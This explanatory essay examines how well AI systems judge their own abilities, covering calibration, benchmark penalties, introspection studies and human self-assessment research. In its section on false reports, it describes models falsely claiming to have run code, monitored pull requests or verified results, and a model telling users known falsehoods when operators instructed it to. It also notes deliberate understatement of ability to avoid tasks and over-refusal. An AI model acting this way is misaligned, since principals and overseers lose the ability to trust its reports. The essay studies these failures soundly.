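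Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and no answer scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)k on average, which is positive only when p > k/(1 + k). A grader who wants answers only above some confidence t should therefore set the penalty k at t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
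|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

Kalai and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state a confidence threshold in their instructions, so that a model can decline to answer when its confidence is below the threshold. They give the penalty for a wrong answer at the 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.

This is the same as the manager's decision rule. In the earlier database migration example, a success is worth 6 more than keeping the task and a failure is worth 34 less. The matching penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 34/6, or about 5.7 points, and the threshold is 0.85. A test with no penalty suits the very few principals who lose nothing when the agent fails.

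SWE-bench, the family of code-repair tests behind several of the results above, is one of the nine benchmarks. An agent that reports that it can't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch. If developers train and select agents for scores like these, they don't reward agents for giving up. This is consistent with the results in *CURA*, where the stronger computer-use agent never declared failure.

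The grading argument explains why AI systems attempt everything better than it explains why they are so confident. A test that counts only right answers doesn't score stated confidence, so a model could guess every time, say it was only 10% sure, and lose no marks. Claude Opus 5.5 did something close to this when it guessed who had written texts and stated low confidence. Grading has even less bearing on forecasts of success on a whole task, because most tests don't include them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that training optimises what developers measure, and that they generally do not measure calibration. This neglect can explain why nobody corrected the models' confidence, but not why it is so often too high.

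### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does penalize wrong guesses. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is, in effect, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as zero. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined.

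Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), which drops questions that had become too easy, gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. But Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is more than two thirds of those it didn't get right. That share, the hallucination rate, is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong.

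Which of the two is better depends on what a wrong answer costs. The table applies different penalties to those percentages.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 68 | 59 |
| 1 (the benchmark's own) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

The last row shows how ranking models by accuracy alone can favour the one a cautious principal would least want to rely on. It is not a prediction, because Fable 5.1 might abstain more if its instructions described the heavier penalty.

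A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. In June 2026, on the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that small can't answer many questions on 42 professional topics correctly, so it most likely declined almost all of them. A system that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero.

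The benchmark consists of factual questions, which a model answers from memory. It measures whether a model refrains from answering when it doesn't know something, which may be weak evidence of whether the same model would decline a migration it would fail to do correctly.

### Why they sound surer than they should

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they would prefer. Raters often can't check whether an answer is right, and they can easily mistake a firm tone for knowledge. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes research that found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct,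 and that training with such a reward model makes a system overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the problem gets worse when a language model, rather than a person, grades the answers.

The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to the options matched its accuracy almost perfectly, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error rose to 0.074. Kalai and colleagues explain why the pretrained model was so well calibrated. Pretraining penalises a model for probabilities that don't match the text, so a systematically overconfident model could lower its penalty just by scaling its probabilities down.

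A small example shows why reinforcement learning lacks this safeguard. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A. The average penalty in pretraining is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.6, the honest figure. If training instead pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

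0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is largest at q = 1. The model earns most by always giving answer A. Its probabilities then no longer show that A is wrong four times in ten.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same data. One copy was trained to imitate correct answers, which uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining. It ended with an expected calibration error of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. The copy trained by reinforcement learning ended with a calibration error of 0.135, and one trained on pairs of better and worse answers showed a similar pattern. However, the reinforcement-learning copy was slightly better calibrated than the starting model because training had brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment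 can't show how much that earlier training harmed calibration.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which is how developers now train much of a model's skill in mathematics and coding. The models grew more confident during the training, and their overconfidence got worse. No human rater is involved in this kind of training, so raters' preference for confident prose can't be the whole cause. But the training worsened a fault these models already had, since their calibration errors on mathematical problems were above 0.3 before it began. Those errors are far larger than GPT-4's on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model that has written out a long derivation tends to commit to its conclusion.

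The GPT-4 graphs describe the probabilities a model assigns to its next word, which most users never see. A principal instead reads a number that the model states in its answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that after post-training, these stated figures are often better calibrated than the underlying probabilities. Post-training may therefore do less damage to the calibration of stated figures than the GPT-4 graphs suggest, though the previous section's results show that these figures can be far too high.

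The chat format seems to contribute to overconfidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. A principal could try presenting an agent's plan as somebody else's before asking how likely it is to work. This probably won't be enough on its own, because fresh agents judging finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study were still heavily overconfident.

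### Why they sometimes underrate themselves

Trained modesty is a learned habit of disclaiming or hedging regardless of whether the system can do the task. It can arise in the same way as overconfidence. If example answers and raters favour "I'm only an AI and may be wrong" on medical or legal questions, a model learns to say it where people like to see it, whether or not it would get the question wrong. Developers now treat excess caution as a fault and test for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary caveats.

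A model's information about itself is also out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September and gives the models' knowledge cutoff as June 2026. No user could have reviewed either model by June, so any training text about Claude's performance in use described earlier, mostly weaker versions. A developer can add a description of the new model late in training or in its standing instructions, but can't add results from work that nobody has given it yet.

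Old text may also explain why the agents in *AgentTime* mostly overestimated how long they would take. Nearly everything written about how long work takes describes people doing it, and an agent that relies on that text will overestimate its own time.

The same model can search the web in one product and not in another, and unless its instructions list its tools, any answer it gives about them is a guess. Safeguards can also differ between products. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, but Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block certain work in biology and computer security. If a biologist asks whether the model can help with a particular experiment, the right answer may depend on which product they are using. Many systems also respond "I can't help with that" when they are able to do something but not permitted to. A principal who gets this response may want to ask whether the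 system lacks the ability or the permission, since a different product or permission might remove the obstacle.

Studies that directly measure AI systems denying abilities they have are harder to find than studies of overconfidence. In the clearest cases from the studies above, Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its success rate on trivia, and Claude Opus 4.5 underestimated its success rate when it was three quarters of the way through code repairs. Both errors are much smaller than the overestimates of 40 points or more on coding. This imbalance may arise partly because researchers prefer to test hard tasks, while understatement would show up mostly on easy ones. A system may also understate its abilities deliberately, for instance to avoid a task or a restriction.

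### False reports of finished work

Overclaiming does the most damage when it concerns work the principal believes is done. In April 2025 Transluce, a research laboratory, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it could not run code. When testers questioned such claims, it often defended them with more invented details.

Later models have made the same kind of error at widely different rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with prompts that call for tools the model does not have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of them, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for its successor, Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a command and then a made-up result, whereas Mythos Preview more often replied that it lacked the tool and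 offered an alternative.

An AI system can falsely report doing work that it was able to do. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz highlights failures from that model's system card, including Claude saying it was monitoring pull requests (proposed changes to code) when it was not, and inventing a verification. He complains that Claude could have done the work but didn't. An accurate estimate of Claude's ability would not have protected someone who delegated the work to it.

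OpenAI measures false reports in two tests. The first uses coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into misleading final messages, such as false claims that it completed an action, had access to a tool or checked a result. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misled about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second test gives the model a job that needs web search while the search tool is unavailable, and counts how often the model fails to disclose this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was ten times Astra's. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, and it warns that the coding rates will not match those in real use. The results are therefore good evidence that Astra misleads less often than its predecessor, but they don't reliably show how often customers will receive a false report.

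OpenAI ran a simulation that comes closer to ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model redo the final turn. A monitoring model then looked for misaligned behaviour and graded its severity from 0 to 4. It flagged behaviour of severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists overstating confidence and overclaiming success as typical low-severity cases, but the flags also cover other misbehaviour, so the rate for overclaiming alone must be lower. More serious flags were rare, at 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

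The monitor judged each case partly by reading the model's private reasoning, so it is better at catching a false claim when the reasoning shows that the model skipped the tests than when the reasoning wrongly concludes that the patch works. The second kind of error does a principal just as much harm, and these percentages may leave out much of it.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without reference material, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. So a developer can reduce one form of overclaiming while another grows, and a principal shouldn't assume that a model that reports honestly on whether it completed a task will also be careful about what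 it doesn't know.

AI systems probably make false completion reports for a reason similar to why they guess. If the scorer reads the final message without checking what happened, a false report of success gets the same score as a true one. Where agents could run a reliable proof checker, as in *AutoformBench*, their reports were almost always right.

### What the developers ask of their models

Both companies have published documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should express uncertainty when it reaches the limits of its knowledge or reasoning, especially where the uncertainty should affect what the user does. The spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

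That order differs from the usual grading in two ways. It ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, as a penalty for wrong answers would. It also ranks a hedged right answer below a confident one, so needless hedging counts as a fault. A model would never achieve the best outcome if it hedged every answer, and would sometimes produce the worst if it never hedged.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also meet the standards of a conscientious professional, who is honest about what they did and didn't do, how sure they are of their conclusions, and any mistakes they made. The constitution lists needless caveats among the failings of an over-cautious assistant.

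These rules cover most of what a principal would want from a self-assessment. But they require a model to report its confidence faithfully, and a model that is sincerely wrong about its chances can do that and still mislead. Models also break the rules. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions from whoever set up the system to say things it knew to be false. This matters to a principal who uses an agent through another company's product, because the seller writes those instructions and may want the agent to sound capable.

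### Is modesty the safer mistake?

An AI has some reason to err on the side of modesty, since overconfidence can lose a company its database. In the model by Huang and colleagues, underrating the AI did less harm than overrating it by the same amount. The manager's figures also support this, since delegating to the 60% agent that claims 90% leaves her 10 worse off than keeping the task.

For a routine job at which the agent succeeds 95% of the time, delegating is worth 9.5 − 1.5 = 8, compared with 4 for keeping the job. If the agent understates its chance of success as 80%, which is below her threshold of 85%, she keeps the job and forgoes 4. She therefore loses as much from one overclaim as from two and a half needless disclaimers. An agent that understates its ability is better for her than one that overstates it only if she has fewer than two and a half routine jobs for every risky one,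 and in many offices routine work is far more common than that. If she lost 300 from a failure instead of 30, she would do better to keep even the routine job, so the agent's understatement would help her.

This comparison treats modesty as a fixed discount on every estimate. A manager who noticed the discount could add it back, but like the uniform subtraction in the first section, this would correct only the average. She still wouldn't know which jobs would fail. Suppose three of her ten jobs will fail and her engineer has time to review three. If the agent attaches the same warning to all ten, the engineer has to pick at random and will catch 0.9 failures on average. If the agent warns about only three jobs and is right about two, the engineer can review those three and catch two failures.

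A disclaimer that comes with every job also doesn't help the manager decide which jobs to check. If she has checked twenty jobs with the same disclaimer and nineteen were fine, she learns from the next disclaimer only that the agent fails about one time in twenty. She could reasonably stop reading it, but then she will miss the one disclaimer that the agent had a particular reason to give, if it uses the same words.

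Caution is much more useful when it is specific. In the dark-mode task from Kaddour and colleagues' study, the assessor warned early that the exact name of a browser setting was missing. A principal who reads that warning can supply the name.

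## Does an AI know its own abilities better than an outside observer does?

When the manager asks the coding agent about its chances with the database, she assumes it can judge them better than she can. That may be true if it has read the database schema and she hasn't, but any other model could read the same schema. The agent's 90% estimate deserves more weight than an outside forecast only if the agent has privileged access, meaning information about its own ability that an outside observer lacks. The estimate may also be inflated, because the agent's developer earns money when people use it and its training may have rewarded it for sounding sure.

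Researchers can test for privileged access by asking a model to predict its own results and asking a second model, with the same information, to predict them too. If the first model has privileged access, its predictions should be more accurate than those of an equally capable second model.

### Two models judge themselves and each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The researchers then trained copies of each model to predict whether a given model's answers were right. Each copy learned from about 10,000 graded examples and was tested on about 3,500 new ones. Some copies saw only the question, as a system does when it states its confidence before answering, while others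 also saw the answer.

| Judge | Whose answers | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | its own | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | its own | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama's | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, including Llama's own. For answers Qwen could see, Xiao and colleagues attribute its lead to knowing more of the right answers, which lets it recognise more of the wrong ones.

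Averaging across the two models removes the effect of one being a better judge overall. When the models saw only the question, their average AUROC was slightly higher for judging themselves (0.755) than for judging each other (0.743). When they also saw the answer, it was slightly lower for judging themselves (0.813) than for judging each other (0.830). Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

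The paper mostly compares accuracy, which is how often a judge correctly predicts whether the model will get a question right, but this is a weak test here. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a judge that always predicted success would also be right about 78% of the time. The trained judges that saw only Llama's questions scored 77.6% and 78.2%. The AUROC figures are more informative because a judge can't raise them by always predicting success.

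Training might have hidden self-knowledge the models already had, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without training them as judges. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, including its own. Mistral-7B was the worst judge of its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.844 for Qwen3-8B. This is possibly because a false belief that leads a model to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer. An outsider with different gaps in its knowledge has a better chance of noticing the error.

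### A judge trained on eight models' records

If a model has no special insight into its own answers, a judge should lose nothing by learning from other models' results. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded MMLU answers of eight models, telling it which model had written each answer, and called the result a generalized correctness model. The table compares it with models' judgements of their own answers, using expected calibration error (lower is better) and AUROC.

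| Whose answers | Judge | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | itself, untrained | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B | eight-model judge | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | itself, trained on its own record | 0.035 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | eight-model judge | 0.021 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-32B | itself, untrained | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3-32B | eight-model judge | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The large gap for Llama3-70B exaggerates the benefit of an outside view, because it comes from comparing a trained judge with an untrained one. The Qwen3-8B rows give a fairer comparison, since both judges started as the same model and were trained. The eight-model judge still did better, but it learned from eight times as many examples. When both kinds of judge trained for as long as they kept improving, the eight-model judge's lead in judging Llama3.1-8B fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

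Qwen3-32B was not among the eight models, so the judge had not learned from its record. The judge still ranked the larger model's answers slightly better than that model did. Much of what the judge had learned must therefore apply to language models in general, such as which questions are hard for them and what their wrong answers tend to look like.

The judge saw the answers in all these comparisons, which a principal can't do before delegating. When it saw only the question, its AUROC for Llama3.1-8B fell from 0.890 to 0.781, still above the 0.735 of a judge trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record. On TriviaQA, which was new to the first judge, it ranked answers well but had a calibration error of 0.105. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new data cut the error to 0.031.

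Xiao and colleagues tested their method mostly on knowledge questions, although it also did well on a test of writing database queries. They used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well below today's frontier. None had to carry out a multi-step task, where an agent's habits may matter as much as its knowledge.

### Three meanings of self-knowledge

Other researchers do find signs of self-knowledge, partly because they look for different things. Suppose the agent is about to overlook an undocumented table during the migration. Its activations, the numbers its network computes as it works, may differ from those in a run that goes well. A researcher who could read them might then foresee the failure from information inside the network, whether or not the agent could put that information into words.

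The agent might also be able to report the information by lowering its estimate from 90% to 60%. Or it might act on the information without reporting it, by making a backup first. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, for instance, Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions about contracts were a better guide to its ability than its stated probabilities.

Someone who asks an AI how likely it is to succeed at a task relies on what the AI can report about its own abilities. If they instead let the AI choose its own tasks or decide when to ask for help, they rely on the knowledge of its abilities that it uses to make those decisions.

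### What the activations contain

Many studies have shown that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, can predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. That doesn't establish that the model has information about its abilities that an outside observer lacks. The activations also represent the question, so a probe may be detecting that the question is hard, which a probe might also detect from another model's activations.

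*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare probes of a model's own activations with probes of another model's activations on the same questions. Across all the questions, the models' own activations gave no consistent advantage.

However, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so an outsider that knew only its own results could predict the other model's results about 80% of the time. This overlap could hide any private information. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the kind Kadavath and colleagues had used in their comparison.

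On these contested questions, a model's own activations did have an advantage for facts. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the gain in AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034. There was no such gain in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that whether a model can recall a fact depends on its own memory, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which is available to any model. Consistent with this, the advantage for facts was absent in the network's early layers and grew in the later ones.

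This is good evidence of privileged access, but it has little practical use so far. The reported gains imply that even the probes of a model's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the contested TriviaQA questions. Low scores are expected there, because choosing contested questions removes most of the difficulty that the models share. Still, a principal who relied on the private signal alone would do little better than guessing.

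Activations may be more informative about a particular attempt than about the task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined them early in a model's reasoning, before it had settled on an answer. Once question difficulty was accounted for, the activations added little to predictions of which questions the model would get right. But they could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. If this also holds for agents, a probe could warn a principal partway through a run that it is going badly, even if the probe was no help in choosing the task. Only someone with access to the model's internals can build such a probe, which for most commercial systems means the developer.

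### What a model can report

The best-known evidence that models can report private information about themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its response, or whether it would favour the option that brought more wealth. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. Before training, they did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

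The researchers then trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same examples. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. Training on more examples didn't close the gap. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

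Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out the start of its response internally and uses that to answer the question about it. That would explain why the models failed when the response was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of their response. A migration involves far more steps than a story, so an agent could hardly work it out internally beforehand.

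A model could also predict its behaviour perfectly without being able to tell whether that behaviour was correct. A model that mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia can predict that it will answer "Sydney", but not that this answer is wrong. Self-prediction helps a model judge its competence only when its failures come with some sign it can detect, such as several answers seeming about equally likely. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared in one of Binder and colleagues' tests that comes closer to a judgement of reliability. The task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time.

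Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*) question whether a model must be introspecting if it predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider does. A model resembles itself more than it does any other, so its answers may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no inner access. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting values before training. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which word was more likely to come next, and compared its answers with the probabilities it and the other models gave to those sentences and words.

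If the models could introspect, each one's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than a near-twin's, but they did not. The models had no training in self-prediction, which may be why the result differs from Binder and colleagues'. None of the questions concerned the models' competence. Song and colleagues acknowledged that larger, closed models might do better. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training, though success on one task does not readily carry over to another.

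### Noticing a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested introspection by altering a model's activations. He first recorded the pattern that a concept produces in the network. For example, he subtracted the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capitals. He then added the pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It said so before it had written anything from which it could have worked this out.

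Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero for them, so these were not lucky guesses. It also describes a study by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of training let models detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of new concepts. Models may therefore be able to report on their activations better than they do by default.

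In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Lindsey's experiment requires privileged access but doubt that the models recognise an intervention as such. They added a condition that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models may only have detected that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, which might do better.

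This dispute matters less for delegation than for theories of mind, because a warning that something is unusual would help the manager even if the agent couldn't tell where the oddity came from. But agents usually fail because of ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an instruction, and these experiments don't show that models detect anything unusual when they make such mistakes. Lindsey himself stresses that introspection usually fails and that injection is unlike anything a model encounters in normal use.

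### What a model uses when deciding

Researchers can also look for self-knowledge in what a model does rather than what it says. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. The model has seen how well the teammate does on similar questions, and its goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The researchers had already asked the model every question, so they could check whether it kept the ones it had answered correctly.

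Eight of eleven models improved the team's accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. Some of the failures were due to poor judgement about when to delegate. Grok-3, for example, passed on too many questions, while GPT-4.1 kept too many. Self-knowledge was measured separately, as the correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly before, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Most models scored above 0, and the best scored 0.32. At 0.32, a model that knew half the answers and kept half the questions would correctly choose whether to keep a question 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

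Several models still showed some self-knowledge after the researchers adjusted for surface features of the questions. This doesn't show that the models had privileged access to their own abilities, because a question can be hard for reasons that aren't apparent from its surface features, and an outside model might have recognised those questions as hard too. It would be more convincing if a model chose to attempt questions that it could answer but similar models could not.

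### How far the findings agree

Many of these results are compatible if a model's success depends partly on difficulties that all models share and partly on traits specific to that model. On a typical test, shared difficulty accounts for most of the predictable variation, so an outsider can predict the model's success as well as the model can. The model's private information shows up when researchers select questions on which models differ, or ask about short responses that only one model would give. Xiao and colleagues found no overall advantage for the model, but they did not separate out the questions on which models differ, so it could still have a small advantage on those.

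The most capable models Lindsey tested were the best at noticing injected concepts, which suggests that introspection may improve as models do, and the tests that found no advantage used open models that are now old. But noticing an injected concept is very different from forecasting success at a task, and frontier models could get better at noticing without becoming better forecasters.

For now, the manager has little reason to trust the agent's forecast more than that of an equally capable model with the same information. She could describe the agent, its tools and the job to a model from another developer and ask for its forecast. If the two disagree, she shouldn't assume the agent is right just because it is judging itself. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may be overconfident for the same reasons.

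### The experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have compared self-prediction with outside prediction on multi-step tasks. A good test would use two agents from different developers with similar overall success rates. Each model would first forecast its own success rate and the other's on each task. Both agents would then attempt each task 32 times, as in Suvarna and colleagues' study, which would give a reasonable estimate of each agent's chances. Both models would need the same description of the tools and the same records of past results. The researchers should train them on those records, since Binder and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction only after training.

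The important comparison is between the average quality of the two agents' forecasts about themselves and that of their forecasts about each other, especially on tasks where their success rates differ widely. On Suvarna and colleagues' web-connection task, for example, GLM-5.2 usually succeeded and Qwen3.5-9B never did, though both had been equally confident. Adding a model closely related to one of the agents as a third forecaster would address Song and colleagues' objection. If that model predicted the agent's success as well as the agent itself did, resemblance could explain the advantage of self-forecasts.

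The researchers could repeat the forecasts halfway through each run and let the outsider read everything the working agent had read and written, including its private reasoning. If the outsider couldn't see that reasoning, the agent might forecast more accurately only because it had read more.

If neither agent forecast its own results better than the other agent did, even on tasks where their results differed, a principal could treat an agent's self-assessment like any outside forecast. That result seems likelier for forecasts made before the work, since Binder and colleagues' models failed on long responses, but a small study could not establish it. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had intervals about 0.25 wide around each AUROC, while the advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on contested trivia questions was at most a few hundredths. Detecting an effect that small would probably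 take thousands of tasks.

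## What does research on human self-judgement show, and does it carry over to AI?

If the manager doubts the agent's forecast, she could give the migration to her engineer instead and ask how likely the engineer is to succeed. But people misjudge themselves too. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a 2004 review by the psychologists David Dunning, Chip Heath and Jerry Suls, reports that other people sometimes predict a person's results better than that person does. Some of the causes psychologists have proposed for these errors would affect any judge with imperfect information, including an AI, but others depend on memory or vanity, which an AI may not have.

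### Monitoring, control and cues

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided it into monitoring, which is judging how one's own learning or reasoning is going, and control, which is acting on that judgement. A student is monitoring when she decides that she knows a chapter, and she exercises control when she closes the book. For the agent, the 90% estimate comes from monitoring, and a decision to make a backup first would be control. One can improve without the other. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more work but got no better at telling which problems it could solve.

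Behaviour can also reveal confidence that an animal cannot put into words. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) describes research in which rats waited longer for a food reward when they were more confident in a decision. This pattern closely matched the confidence that people and monkeys reported.

Koriat (1997) argued that people can't simply look up how well they know something, so they infer it from cues. Some cues come from the material, such as how hard it looks, and others from the conditions of study, such as how often the student has read the chapter. A third kind comes from the experience itself, especially fluency, or how easily the text reads or an answer comes to mind. These cues are useful as long as they correlate with real knowledge. A student who rereads a chapter finds it easier each time and may conclude that she has learned it, then discover in the exam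 that she can't reproduce it.

The assessors in Kaddour and colleagues' study made a similar error when a tidy but faulty patch for the dark-mode setting raised their confidence. A model can make this error without experiencing fluency. Any judge will make it if it relies on a cue that good and bad work share, and failed patches often look as tidy as successful ones.

### How well self-ratings match performance

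*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' ratings. The meta-analyses covered more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014). The average correlation was 0.29. If both measures follow a bell curve, then when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating performs better about 59% of the time.

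That figure resembles the AUROCs of around 0.6 that several AI systems achieved on coding tasks, but Zell and Krizan's correlation compares people with each other, while the AUROC compares tasks attempted by one system. A correlation also can't show overconfidence, because it would stay the same if everyone raised their self-rating by ten points.

The correlation varied with what people were rating and when.

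| Comparison | Correlations |
|---|---|
| A specific ability / a general one | 0.28 / 0.18 |
| A simple task / a highly complex one | 0.32 / 0.20 |
| A familiar task / an unfamiliar one | 0.32 / 0.26 |
| Rating after the task / before it | 0.29 / 0.27 |

These differences are only suggestive, because those for complexity and familiarity come from two meta-analyses each, and Zell and Krizan did not test any of the differences for statistical significance. Still, they give the manager a reason to ask her engineer about this migration rather than databases in general. They also suggest that the engineer's answer will be less reliable than one about a simple task the engineer does every week.

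Surprisingly, people's ratings were hardly more accurate after the task than before it. Zell and Krizan suggest that people who think well of themselves find the task easier even when they do no better than others, so doing it does not correct a mistaken self-image. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, AI agents' estimates were also no better at distinguishing successes from failures after the work than before it, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

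Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies comparing doctors' self-ratings with an external measure, such as an exam or an observer's rating. In 13 of the 20 comparisons, the two had little or no relationship, or an inverse one. In one study, 62 hospital residents rated their ability to critically appraise a medical article, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with their scores. In another, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine. Their explanations rarely matched their ratings and never exceeded them.

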